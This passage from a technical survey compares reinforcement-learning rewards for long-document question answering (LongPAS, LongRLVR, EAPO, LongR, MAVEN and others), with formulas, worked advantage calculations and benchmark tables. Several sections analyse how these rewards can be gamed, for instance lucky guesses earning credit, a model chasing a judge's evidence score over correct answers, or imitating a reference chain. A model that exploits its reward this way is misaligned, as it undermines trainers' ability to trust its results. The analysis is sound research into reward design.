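| LongPAS (Peng and colleagues) | Judge and text similarity, using a reference solution | Each reasoning step | Each step, in wrong rollouts only |
| MAVEN (Gao and Marttinen) | Frozen verifier that has the right answer | Each change to a list of evidence | The tokens that made the change |

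Yu and colleagues score every quotation separately, but they average the scores and add the result to the answer reward. A useless quotation therefore gets the same advantage as a useful one in the same rollout. Gao and Marttinen use the same kind of scorer but keep the values separate. Their model can add a passage to its evidence and later remove it. They compare additions only with other additions, and removals only with other removals. If the model adds a distractor and then removes it, the addition can get a negative advantage and the removal a positive one.

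### How LongPAS scores steps

Peng and colleagues designed LongPAS (Long-context Process Advantage Shaping) for "almost-there" rollouts, which contain many correct steps but end in a wrong answer.

Judging which steps are correct requires a reference reasoning chain for each question, which comes from the way the questions are built. Facts extracted from Wikipedia pages are connected into a graph, and each question starts as a path of 2 to 30 links through it. Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the path into a question and disguises some of the details, and the path serves as the reference chain. One question asks about the villain of a 1937 novel, but describes the novel only by the year in which it is partly set, which the model has to work out from a sitcom and a video game. The questions used in training had paths of about nine links on average and documents of 20,000 to 60,000 tokens.

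During training, the model answers each question eight times in numbered steps. It also writes one extra solution with the reference chain in its prompt, which turns the chain into ordinary prose in the model's own style. LongPAS compares each step of a wrong rollout with this reference solution in two ways:

- Validity is 1 if a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, finds the content of the step in the reference solution, and 0 if it doesn't.
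- Relevance is the similarity between the step and the reference solution, according to a model that represents the meaning of texts as vectors.

The advantage of step j in rollout i is then

$$A_{i,j} = A_i\,(1 - f_i\,v_{i,j}\,s_{i,j})$$

where A_i is the ordinary GRPO advantage, f_i is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, v_{i,j} is the validity and s_{i,j} is the similarity.

Suppose a wrong rollout has an advantage of −1. A valid step with a similarity of 0.8 gets −1 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.2, while a step that the judge can't find in the reference keeps the full −1. In the group from the start of this section, the right quotation in the miscounting rollout would get about −0.2, and the miscount would stay at −1.

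LongPAS never gives a step in a wrong rollout a positive advantage, because Peng and colleagues worry that doing so would encourage steps that look plausible but don't lead to the right answer. Valid steps can still have a positive average advantage across all rollouts. For example, if a valid step with a similarity of 0.8 is equally common in right and wrong rollouts, and half of the rollouts are right, its average advantage rises from 0 to (1 − 0.2)/2 = +0.4.

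Calling this score "validity" is a little misleading, because the judge is told to check whether the step appears in the reference solution, not whether it is correct or necessary. A correct step that takes another route to the answer keeps its full penalty, and a step that only restates the question might be excused.

The reference solution can also be wrong, because the model writes it. Peng and colleagues tested the chains on questions that Qwen3-4B had failed in all eight attempts. Even with the chain in the prompt, the instruct version got only 32% right on its first try. The training set leaves out the hardest questions, so its reference solutions are probably better than the ones in this test.

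### What LongPAS achieved

Peng and colleagues trained six models with GRPO and with LongPAS on the same questions. The multi-hop column is an average over 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and each cell gives the GRPO score followed by the LongPAS score:

| Model | FRAMES | LongBench v2 | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.0 → 60.6 | 28.9 → 29.6 | 61.5 → 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.0 → 55.8 | 31.0 → 33.7 | 58.8 → 70.8 |
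| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.9 → 64.9 | 42.1 → 42.9 | 69.3 → 72.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 66.3 → 68.9 | 47.9 → 49.1 | 73.0 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 → 64.8 | 41.8 → 42.3 | 69.5 → 72.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 69.7 → 71.8 | 44.5 → 54.3 | 75.0 → 76.5 |

The gains on FRAMES are consistent, at 2 to 5 points. The multi-hop gains are large for the two oldest models and small or absent for the 30-billion-parameter ones. On LongBench v2, four of the six gains are between 0.5 and 1.2 points, within the sampling error. Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.7 points higher with LongPAS than with GRPO, but only because GRPO had lowered its score. Its score before training was 33.6, almost the same as with LongPAS.

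LongPAS also scored below GRPO on some subsets, which the averages don't show. On LongBench v2 questions about several documents, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 50.4 with GRPO and 42.4 with LongPAS. With LongPAS, its scores on code and dialogue were higher by about as much or more. These subsets are small, so part of the variation is noise.

The largest gain on LongBench v2, nearly 10 points, is hard to attribute to step-level credit. Thinking models reason at length before they write the numbered steps, and LongPAS gives every token of that reasoning the same advantage, the average over the steps that follow. If half of those steps are valid with a similarity of 0.8, and the rollout's advantage is −1, all of the earlier reasoning gets −0.6, including any mistakes. For these models, LongPAS mostly reduces the penalty for whole rollouts that resemble the reference.

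Perhaps milder penalties help in themselves, whichever steps they apply to. One of Peng and colleagues' ablations, in which they removed parts of the method from Qwen3-4B-Instruct's training, comes close to testing this:

| Training | FRAMES | LongBench v2 | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9 | 42.1 | 69.3 |
| LongPAS without validity | 62.7 | 41.2 | 68.3 |
| LongPAS without relevance | 63.2 | 42.0 | 70.3 |
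| LongPAS with references written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9 | 42.5 | 71.7 |
| Full LongPAS | 64.9 | 42.9 | 72.3 |

Without the validity check, the penalty for every step in a wrong rollout is reduced in proportion to the step's similarity, whether or not the judge would find the step in the reference. This version kept almost half the gain on FRAMES but did slightly worse than GRPO on the other two benchmarks. So milder penalties may explain part of the FRAMES result, but the judge's check seems to matter too. A cleaner test would reduce all penalties by the same amount.

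LongPAS seems to help about equally whether questions need short or long chains of reasoning. With Qwen3-4B on FRAMES, it beat GRPO by 3.6 points on questions with up to three links, 4.9 on those with four to six, and 4.1 on those with seven or more. These results don't really support Peng and colleagues' claim that the benefit is especially clear on questions that need long chains.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning itself changed. On the training questions, the LongPAS model's rollouts contained more of the reference chain's links than the GRPO model's did, and about 60% of the chain's entities compared with 56%. These measures are close to what the method encourages, so a model could score higher by imitating the reference without getting much better at finding evidence in new documents.

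### Why correct answers keep their full reward

When a rollout's answer is correct, f_i is 0, so LongPAS leaves the advantage at A_i. In the example group, every token in the MrBeast rollout would still get +1, including those in the irrelevant quotation. LongPAS avoids penalizing good steps in failed rollouts, but it gives an ungrounded correct answer the same advantage as GRPO does.

Peng and colleagues do not check the steps of successful rollouts, so that the model can explore different ways of reaching the answer. This is sensible because they score steps against a reference that follows one path through the facts, while a document may support several. If steps had to match the reference, a model that found the same figure in another table would lose credit even though its answer was grounded. Checking correct answers this way would therefore require a judge that can recognize other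 valid evidence.

LongPAS might even weaken the correction against guessing in thinking models. In the third section's four-option example, with a fifth of the rollouts grounded, right guesses got +0.64 and wrong ones −0.36, for an average of −0.11. If LongPAS reduced the penalty on the reasoning behind wrong guesses by 40%, the average would be 0.25 × 0.64 − 0.75 × 0.216, which is almost zero. The risk is smaller for the other models because they write their reasoning in numbered steps. A step containing a wrong guess shouldn't match the reference, so it would keep its full penalty.

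## Rewards for selecting the right passages

LongRLVR and EAPO, unlike LongPAS, check the evidence behind correct answers. Both make the model present its evidence before it answers and add a score for that evidence to the reward. An ungrounded correct answer therefore gets a lower reward than a grounded one, but often still enough for training to reinforce it.

### How LongRLVR scores a list of passages

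Chen and colleagues split each document into numbered chunks. The model first lists the numbers of the chunks it considers useful and then writes its answer. A short program can compare two lists of numbers, so scoring the evidence doesn't require a judge.

Recall alone would be a bad score, because the model could get full marks by listing every chunk. Precision alone would reward it for listing one safe chunk and stopping. LongRLVR combines the two in the F-beta score:

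$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

P is precision, R is recall, and β sets how much more recall counts than precision. With β at 1, this is the F1 score from the second section. Chen and colleagues set β to 2, which favors recall. For the bond question, whose evidence set is passages 128 and 129 out of about four hundred, the scores are:

| Passages listed | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
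|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 129 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 128, 129 and 130 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 129 only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| All of them | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

F1 gives nearly the same score to the list with one passage too many and the list with one too few. F2 favors the first list by a much wider margin, which makes sense because only that list is enough to answer the question.

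The reward for evidence has two parts:

$$r_{\text{ctx}} = \eta\,F_\beta + (1-\eta)\,r_{\text{ans}}\,F_\beta$$

The model earns the first part whether or not its answer is right, and the second only if it is. The weight η is 0.1, and the total reward is r_ans + r_ctx. A right answer therefore earns 1 + F and a wrong one earns 0.1F. With a perfect list, a right answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0.1.

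The unconditional reward of 0.1 has little effect in a group that contains right answers, but it matters when every answer is wrong, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers are wrong and one rollout has a perfect list while the others list nothing useful, the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros. The advantages are then +2.65 and −0.38, the same as for one right answer in eight under an outcome reward. An outcome reward alone would provide no learning signal in this group because all eight rewards would be equal.

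### Where the labels come from

This reward needs questions with a known evidence set. Chen and colleagues made 46,000 of them automatically, starting from about 18,000 books, 16,000 scientific papers and 17,000 code repositories, each between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens long:

1. A program splits each document into 64 chunks, breaking only at the ends of sentences or lines.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar chunks.
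3. Qwen3-235B-A22B reads four randomly chosen clusters, each with at least four chunks. For each cluster it writes three questions with answers, and lists the chunks needed for each.
4. The same model rates all twelve candidates from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and the relevance of the evidence. The best candidate from the document survives if its rating is high enough, with a cutoff of about 9.

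About 90% of the documents produced a question that passed. Either the best of twelve attempts is usually very good, or the model rates its own questions too highly. Higher-rated questions were still better for training. Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored 38.6 on LongBench v2 after training on the top-rated questions, 36.6 with those rated in the middle and 34.8 with the lowest-rated.

The "gold" evidence lists may be incomplete, because the model that wrote each question saw only one cluster and couldn't list passages elsewhere in the document that give the same information. The lists may also include more than the question needs. In the question about the Mehrikans, two of the four listed chunks describe the effects of the climate. A model that omits only the less necessary of these two gets an F2 of 0.79. A model that selects only the chunk about the falling population, which answers most of the question,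 gets 0.29.

The clusters may also make the task easier than real searches. Chunks from one cluster resemble each other in meaning, so a model that has found one can look for others like it. In a multi-hop question, the second passage may be very different in meaning from the first.

### What LongRLVR achieved

Chen and colleagues trained three models for one pass over the data, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Each cell gives the score before training, after training with an outcome reward and after training with LongRLVR:

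| Model | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 / 67.8 / 80.3 | 30.4 / 32.4 / 36.2 | 49.3 / 49.6 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 65.0 / 66.9 / 78.7 | 33.0 / 32.4 / 38.6 | 66.5 / 69.3 / 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 75.2 / 73.2 / 88.9 | 40.2 / 39.8 / 46.5 | 73.6 / 72.3 / 78.4 |

LongRLVR beat the outcome reward in all nine comparisons. The gains were 12 to 16 points on RULER-QA, 4 to 7 on LongBench v2 and 4 to 10 on LongReason. Each score has a sampling error of about two points, so Llama-3.1-8B's 3.8-point gain on LongBench v2 is borderline, but the two Qwen gains on that benchmark are probably real.

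Several results suggest that the models got better at finding passages. The advantage on RULER-QA grows with document length. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it rises from 9 points at 32,000 tokens to 19 points at 128,000 tokens, which is twice the length of the longest training input. Supervised training on the same questions raised no score by more than two points, so the data alone doesn't explain the gains. The model trained with an outcome reward also listed chunks, so listing chunks doesn't explain them either.

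The size of the gains depends on the baseline, however, and the outcome reward did almost nothing here for the two Qwen models. An outside test was less favorable. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained three newer reasoning models with LongRLVR's reward on 18,870 questions of this kind. They also trained the same models with an outcome reward on Wan and colleagues' 1,591 questions. The figures are averages over five long-document benchmarks:

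| Model | Untrained | LongRLVR | Outcome reward, Wan and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.3 | 56.5 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 60.5 | 61.6 | 63.3 |

LongRLVR clearly helped the smallest model and slightly helped the largest, but the third got worse. The two rewards were used with different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Lin and colleagues were also comparing LongRLVR with their own method, so they had no reason to tune it. Still, the 15-point gain over an outcome reward was probably due as much to the older models and the synthetic test as to the reward. Models that already reason at length have less to learn from this reward.

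### Which parts of the reward matter

As the fourth section described, rewarding only the answer left recall flat, and rewarding only the list gave an early gain that faded. Chen and colleagues also varied η for Qwen2.5-7B-1M and Llama-3.1-8B and found that 0.1 worked best. Scores were lower with η at 0, where a wrong answer earns nothing however good its list is, and they attribute this to a lack of signal early in training. Results were also worse with η at 1, where the list earns the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong.

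Lin and colleagues tested a similar choice. Their questions follow chains of eight Wikipedia pages, and their process score is the share of the chain's entities that the response names, divided by the best share in the group. Only right answers receive it:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.7 + 0.3\,r_{\text{entities}} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 59.0 with this rule and 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn the entity score. The second version's answers and entity scores were worse, but its total reward during training was higher because any wrong answer could earn some reward by naming entities. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, since both teams found that unrestricted credit for evidence does harm, and Lin and colleagues didn't try a very small amount.

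Chen and colleagues also found that β values below 2 made the model list too few chunks, while higher values made it list too many irrelevant ones. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3.5 models trained with a reward for using relevant evidence and a separate penalty for using distractors. Combining the two gave the highest average score in all six combinations of model and document length, but the penalty alone, which a model can avoid by citing very little, did worse than the baseline.

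### How EAPO scores quotations

Guan and colleagues' method, EAPO (Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization), doesn't need a list of the right passages. The model must write its response in four tagged parts: an analysis of what the question requires, word-for-word quotations from the document, reasoning based only on those quotations, and the answer. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of zero.

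A judge then receives the question and the quotations from all six rollouts in the group, side by side. It gives each set of quotations a score from 1 (unusable) to 5 (clearly better than the rest), based on relevance, completeness, specificity and consistency. Guan and colleagues scale these scores within the group to a value R_e between 0 and 1. The total reward is

$$R = 0.1\,R_f + 0.3\,R_e + 0.6\,R_a$$

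where R_f is 1 for the correct format and R_a is 1 for a right answer.

A judge can accept a valid passage that no annotator listed. But this judge is given neither the document nor the model's answer, so it can't determine whether all six rollouts missed a passage, or whether the quotations support the answer the model gave. No part of the reward checks that the quoted words occur in the document, although a simple text search could do this.

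The scores are also relative, because the judge is instructed to rate each set of quotations against the others, and scaling within the group makes them more so. If all six rollouts quote the wrong passages, the least bad set may still earn a high R_e, so a high R_e doesn't show that an answer is grounded. Relative scores are still useful for learning, because they give the model a direction in which to improve.

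### EAPO's gains and the weight on evidence

The training set has 4,664 questions. Some are padded MuSiQue questions, and the rest are about long Wikipedia articles and require the model to use tables, sometimes together with the surrounding text. Guan and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks: two sets of hard questions from a collection called SEAL, the three usual multi-hop sets and three parts of LongBench v2. The averages were:

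| Model | Untrained | GRPO | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 |

EAPO scored higher than GRPO in 22 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other two. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain, since some of the test sets are tiny. The thinking model's scores of 59.3, 63.0 and 70.4 on structured data correspond to 16, 17 and 19 right answers out of 27, so EAPO's 7.4-point lead over GRPO would amount to two questions. The largest gain, 8 points for the instruct model, was on MuSiQue, which also supplied much of the training data.

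For the thinking model, Guan and colleagues then varied the weight on evidence, keeping the sum of the evidence and answer weights at 0.9. The average rose to 63.1 at an evidence weight of 0.3 and fell to 59.2 at 0.5, no better than GRPO. They argue that too much weight on the intermediate step distracts the model from the answer.

Working out the rewards suggests a more specific cause:

| Rollout | Evidence weight 0.3 | Evidence weight 0.5 |
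|---|---|---|
| Right answer, R_e = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right answer, R_e = 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, R_e = 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer, R_e = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a weight of 0.3, an ungrounded right answer earns more than a wrong answer with excellent evidence. The order reverses at 0.45, so at 0.5 the model can gain more by getting a high score from the judge than by answering correctly. If this reversal caused the drop, performance should fall sharply around 0.45, which a few more training runs could check.

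The main result for the thinking model is probably slightly inflated, because Guan and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 using scores on the same benchmarks. This problem applies less directly to the other two models, whose gains over GRPO were smaller.

### How EAPO retrains its judge

The judge starts as a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and Guan and colleagues retrain it every 20 steps on recent rollouts. The model's accuracy on MuSiQue kept rising with the retrained judge but stopped improving after about 50 steps with a fixed one.

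The judge is retrained on its own filtered scores because there are no correct labels for the evidence. A rollout passes the filter if it has a high evidence score and a right answer, or a low score and a wrong answer. The filter removes the other two combinations, although the judge's score can be correct in both. A right answer with a low score is often a lucky guess, and a wrong answer with a high score may come from a reasoning mistake after good evidence was selected.

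The filter keeps lucky guesses that the judge wrongly scored as grounded, because they have both high scores and correct answers. Retraining on them then reinforces the judge's error.

How much this matters depends on how often ungrounded answers are right. Suppose there are 100 ungrounded rollouts, and the judge wrongly gives 20% of them a high score regardless of whether the answer is right. The filter then has these effects:

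| Chance that an ungrounded answer is right | Kept with a high score | Kept with a low score | Share of kept scores that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 76 | 1% |
| 25% | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 62% | 12 | 30 | 29% |
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 69% |

The filter removes most of the judge's mistakes on questions that are hard to guess. It makes no difference when the guess rate is 50%, and above that, the retraining data is worse than the judge's unfiltered scores. The 62% row uses the highest rate that Joren and colleagues found for models given insufficient passages, and the 90% row could represent a famous fact that the model remembers.

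MuSiQue questions are fairly safe in this respect, because models rarely answer them correctly without the documents. This may be why retraining made the judge better at picking the best of six sets of evidence. With yes-or-no questions or well-known facts, the same procedure could teach the judge to approve whatever evidence tends to accompany answers from memory. Checking whether a model can answer without the documents, as Peng and colleagues do when they choose questions, would remove many of these cases before they reach the judge.

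### What a lucky guess earns

Both methods apply one total reward to the whole rollout, so an ungrounded right answer gets a single advantage that depends on the rest of its group. In a group of eight rollouts with two grounded right answers, two ungrounded right answers and four wrong answers without evidence, the LongRLVR rewards are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so each ungrounded right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.83 ≈ +0.30.

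If the group instead has four grounded right answers, two ungrounded ones and two wrong answers, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is again 0.83. The ungrounded right answers now get −0.30. Here are the same two groups under several rewards, scoring evidence as either perfect or worthless:

| Reward | Advantage with 2 grounded, 2 ungrounded, 4 wrong | Advantage with 4 grounded, 2 ungrounded, 2 wrong |
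|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| LongTraceRL | +0.63 | +0.06 |
| EAPO | +0.58 | 0 |
| LongRLVR | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Answer counts only with sound evidence | −0.58 | −1.00 |

LongRLVR and EAPO penalize lucky guesses only once the model is already good at the question. Under LongRLVR, the penalty starts when the group's mean reward passes 1, which happens when grounded right answers outnumber wrong ones, while EAPO requires more than twice as many grounded right answers as wrong ones. On hard questions early in training, most answers are wrong, so both methods still reinforce lucky guesses, though less than an outcome reward does.

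The penalty is even smaller when an ungrounded answer cites some of the needed evidence. Suppose the ungrounded answers in these groups list one of two needed chunks and nothing else, for an F2 of 0.56. Each then receives a reward of 1.56 under LongRLVR, and its advantage is +0.74 in the first group and +0.20 in the second. In Lin and colleagues' example of a lucky answer, a model correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" after citing the song "Love Game" where the chain of reasoning requires "Just Dance". With one of eight entities missing, its reward would fall only from 1 to about 0.96.

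These figures make the rewards look weaker against guessing than they are, because what counts is the average over all guesses, including the wrong ones. The third section gave two cases in which an outcome reward favors guessing: a calculation that is harder than guessing among four options, and a famous fact that is easier to remember than to find. With perfect evidence for grounded rollouts and none for the others, the average rewards are:

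| Case | Answer only | LongRLVR | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard calculation, grounded | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Hard calculation, guessed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Famous fact, found in the document | 0.80 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| Famous fact, from memory | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Both evidence rewards reverse the order in both cases, so they encourage the model to look for the evidence even when a guess would do slightly better. This incentive seems a bigger benefit than the reduced advantage for individual lucky guesses.

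This approach depends on the score being accurate. Under LongRLVR, a model that answers from a valid but unlisted passage gets an F2 of 0, so training treats it as if it had guessed. A model that recalls the answer and also lists the right chunks gets the full 2 points, because neither method tests whether the answer depended on the evidence.

### Paying only for supported answers

The last row of the table of advantages shows a stricter rule, which rewards a right answer only if the evidence supports it. An ungrounded right answer then never gets a positive advantage, but much of the learning signal is lost. In the fourth section's four-passage example, about 99% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal if the rule required all four passages.

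Strict rewards have caused the same problem in other fields. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 responses, and some responses with a quality score of about 0.9 received none. Graded rewards gave credit to 62% of the responses. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run with four rollouts per group in which the answer had to match the reference exactly. The answer reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. Partial credit for overlapping words fixed this immediately.

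A graded version of the strict rule would avoid most of the problem. LongRLVR's total reward is r_ans + 0.1F + 0.9 r_ans F. Without the first term, a grounded right answer would score 1, an ungrounded one 0, and a wrong answer with good evidence up to 0.1. The model could still learn to search from groups in which every answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report trying this reward. Its main risk is that the labels may omit a relevant passage, because a right answer based only on that passage would score 0.

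When a system answers from a few retrieved passages, its reward can also depend on whether it recognizes that evidence is missing. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the supporting passages from half of its training questions and requires the model to state whether the evidence is sufficient before it answers. When the passages are missing, the model earns 1.5 points for saying the evidence is insufficient, whatever it then answers. If it says the evidence is sufficient, it earns 0.5 points, and guessing the right answer adds nothing.

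The condition is weaker when the passages are present. If the model correctly declares the evidence sufficient, Zhao and colleagues score its quotation and its answer separately and add the two scores. A right answer with an irrelevant quotation would still earn the points for the answer, so the MrBeast response would receive part of the reward.

*Evidence-RL* (2026) comes closest to the strict rule, in training models to answer questions about images. It also tests dependence, which LongRLVR and EAPO don't. During training, a program blanks out the part of the image that probably contains the evidence, by replacing the model's internal representation of it with an average of its surroundings. It then measures how much less probable the model's answer becomes, and compares this drop with the effect of blanking out other regions of similar size. The result is a margin m between −1 and 1, and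 the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\;g(m) + 0.1\,m$$

where g(m) rises from about 0 to about 1 as the margin increases. In one group, two rollouts correctly answered that a vehicle had four wheels. One had assumed that cars have two in front and two behind, and earned 0.11. The other had counted one in front, two at the back and a spare, and earned 0.78.

With the same data and model, this reward averaged 73.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for rewarding correctness alone. The gap probably overstates the benefit. On one benchmark, MMMU, training for correctness alone cut the score from 66.2 to 36.0, which looks more like the result of a failed training run than of the model learning to guess. Without MMMU, the average lead is about 9 points instead of 12.6.

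A version for long documents would have to delete the quoted passage and recompute the probability of the answer, then repeat this for several other passages, which would add several readings of up to 128,000 tokens to every rollout. This approach would also discourage some answers that users might want. In one test question about the mass of a cement truck, the options are 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces, but the image is blank. The untrained model chose 20 tons and got the point, while the trained one replied that it couldn't tell from the image and was marked wrong.

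## Rewards for passages that make text or answers more predictable

LongRLVR needs a list of the right passages for every training question, and EAPO needs a judge that Guan and colleagues had to keep retraining. A frozen verifier can replace both the list and the judge. LongR uses the verifier's probabilities to measure how much the document helps predict the model's quotations, while MAVEN uses them to measure how much the model's evidence helps predict the right answer.

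### How LongR scores a quotation

LongR prompts the model to copy exact snippets from the document into its reasoning and enclose them in square brackets. A program extracts the snippets and passes them to the verifier, Qwen3-4B.

If the verifier gives a token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Let L(s) be the average loss per token on a snippet s when the verifier sees nothing else, and L(s | x, c) the average loss when the question x and the document c come first. The difference between the two is the information that the question and document provide about the snippet. Yu and colleagues divide it by L(s):

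$$r(s) = \frac{L(s) - L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)} = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

The result, r, is the share of the verifier's uncertainty that the question and document remove. If the loss falls from 4.0 to 0.4, r is 0.9. If the loss doesn't change, r is 0. If the question and document make the snippet harder to predict, r is negative, with no lower limit.

A rollout's evidence reward is the average of r over its distinct snippets, or 0 if it quotes nothing. The rollout also earns 2 points for a right answer and 1 for the correct format.

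Because the reward is an average, it doesn't encourage the model to find every passage it needs. In the bond question, quoting passage 129 alone would earn about as much as quoting both 128 and 129. LongRLVR's score, by contrast, would fall from 1 to 0.56 for the same omission.

### Does the score measure relevance?

The formula doesn't include the right answer. The verifier can copy almost any sentence from the document once the first few words identify it, so an irrelevant quotation should also be easy to predict. The question helps mainly at the start of the quotation, where the verifier has to predict which sentence comes next.

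A rough calculation shows how small this help could be. Suppose a document has 4,000 sentences, and the model quotes a 25-token sentence from it with a loss of 4.0 per token. If the verifier gives every sentence an equal chance of coming next but copies perfectly once the sentence is identified, the total loss is ln 4,000 ≈ 8.3, or 0.33 per token, and r is 0.92. If the question raises the relevant sentence's chance to 50%, r is 0.99. Relevance would then add less than 0.1 to r.

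Yu and colleagues give an example in which the right evidence scores 0.91 and a distractor scores 0.38. But the evidence contains a random identifier, while the distractor is a common-sense statement that the verifier could largely predict without the document. The distractor's low score therefore reflects its predictability and is weak evidence of how the reward treats irrelevant text that is hard to predict.

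Two of their other tests are more informative. In one, they added three irrelevant sentences to a document, containing a rare name, a numerical record and a fact specific to the document. The right evidence always scored higher than these sentences, by an average of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40 respectively. In the other, a document contained two facts with random identifiers, and switching the question from one fact to the other always reversed their ranking. The question clearly affects the score, by more than the rough calculation suggests.

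However, irrelevant quotations still earn a sizable reward. In a separate test, the right evidence averaged about 0.86 wherever it appeared in the document. If it scored about the same here, the sentence with the rare name earned roughly 0.6. That is well above both the near-zero reward that Yu and colleagues expect for irrelevant content and the 0 for quoting nothing.

The planted sentences were also easy to tell apart from the evidence. But a passage about MrBeast's channels closely resembles a question about another YouTuber's channels, so the verifier might rate it nearly as predictable as the right passage.

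### What LongR achieved

Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 20,000 worked solutions and then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Inputs were limited to 16,000 tokens at first and then 32,000. Each cell gives the score after the worked solutions, after training with an outcome reward and after training with LongR:

| Model | LongBench v2 | RULER, 128,000 tokens | InfiniteBench |
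|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6 / 32.8 / 36.2 | 48.0 / 54.9 / 61.5 | 46.7 / 48.1 / 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.7 / 30.4 / 35.4 | 57.2 / 57.9 / 60.7 | 43.1 / 45.0 / 47.6 |

InfiniteBench mixes retrieval, summarization and questions about long texts. LongR beat the outcome reward on all three benchmarks with both models. Its advertised gain of more than 9 points on LongBench v2 is over the weak starting models, but it beats the public releases of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which score 33.0 and 31.5, by 3 to 4 points.

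The main outcome-only baseline used a prompt that, unlike LongR's, didn't mention copying exact snippets. To check whether this mattered, Yu and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with LongR's prompt and an outcome reward. It scored 31.8, a point lower than with the original prompt, so the instruction to quote doesn't explain the gain.

They also compared several versions of the evidence reward on LongBench v2:

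| Evidence reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| L(s) − L(s \| x, c), without dividing | 32.4 | 31.6 |
| 1 if r is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| r | 36.2 | 35.4 |

Without the division, a snippet can earn more simply by being hard to predict, and the model tended to quote wordy or obscure text. If irrelevant quotations earn about 0.6, most of them pass the cutoff of 0.5 in the version that uses one, so that reward barely distinguishes them from good ones. Yet it produced 3.6 of the 5 points that the smaller model gained and 1.3 of the 3.4 that the larger one gained. Some of LongR's benefit may therefore come from encouraging the model to quote the document at all, rather than from teaching it which passages to quote.

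Results on a simple retrieval test fit this reading. The LongR model quoted about as many irrelevant passages as the outcome-only model, so LongR training had neither led it to quote everything for reward nor made it more selective.

A larger verifier made little difference. With verifiers of 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters, the larger model scored 34.6, 36.2 and 36.8. Preventing r from falling below −1 raised its score from 36.2 to 37.0, which is within the noise.

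### How MAVEN scores changes to the evidence

Gao and Marttinen use the verifier to score the right answer instead of the quotation. Their model edits a list of evidence, called a memory, before answering. It can add a passage, remove one, or write a link that explains how two passages together support the answer. It can do these in any order, with at most seven additions, three removals and four links. The model learns the format from about 2,000 worked examples, some of which deliberately add a distractor so that the model learns to remove it.

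Let ℓ(E) be the verifier's average loss per token on the right answer, given the question and a set of evidence E. With no evidence, the loss is ℓ(∅). The value of the evidence is the share of this loss that it removes:

$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(\varnothing) - \ell(E)}{\ell(\varnothing)}$$

The verifier reads only the question and the selected passages, so it costs little to run even when the document is long.

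An addition earns credit in two ways. The immediate gain, g, is the change in V when the model adds the passage. The hindsight credit, h, is how much V would fall if the passage were missing from the final memory. It is zero if the model has dropped the passage by then. The reward combines them:

$$R_{\text{add}} = 0.6\,\text{clip}(g, -0.3, 0.3) + 0.4\,h$$

The clip function limits g to between −0.3 and 0.3. A removal earns the change in V that it causes, with the same limits. For a link between passages i and j in the final memory F, the reward is

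$$R_{\text{link}} = \max\big(0,\; V(F) - V(F \setminus i) - V(F \setminus j) + V(F \setminus \{i,j\})\big)$$

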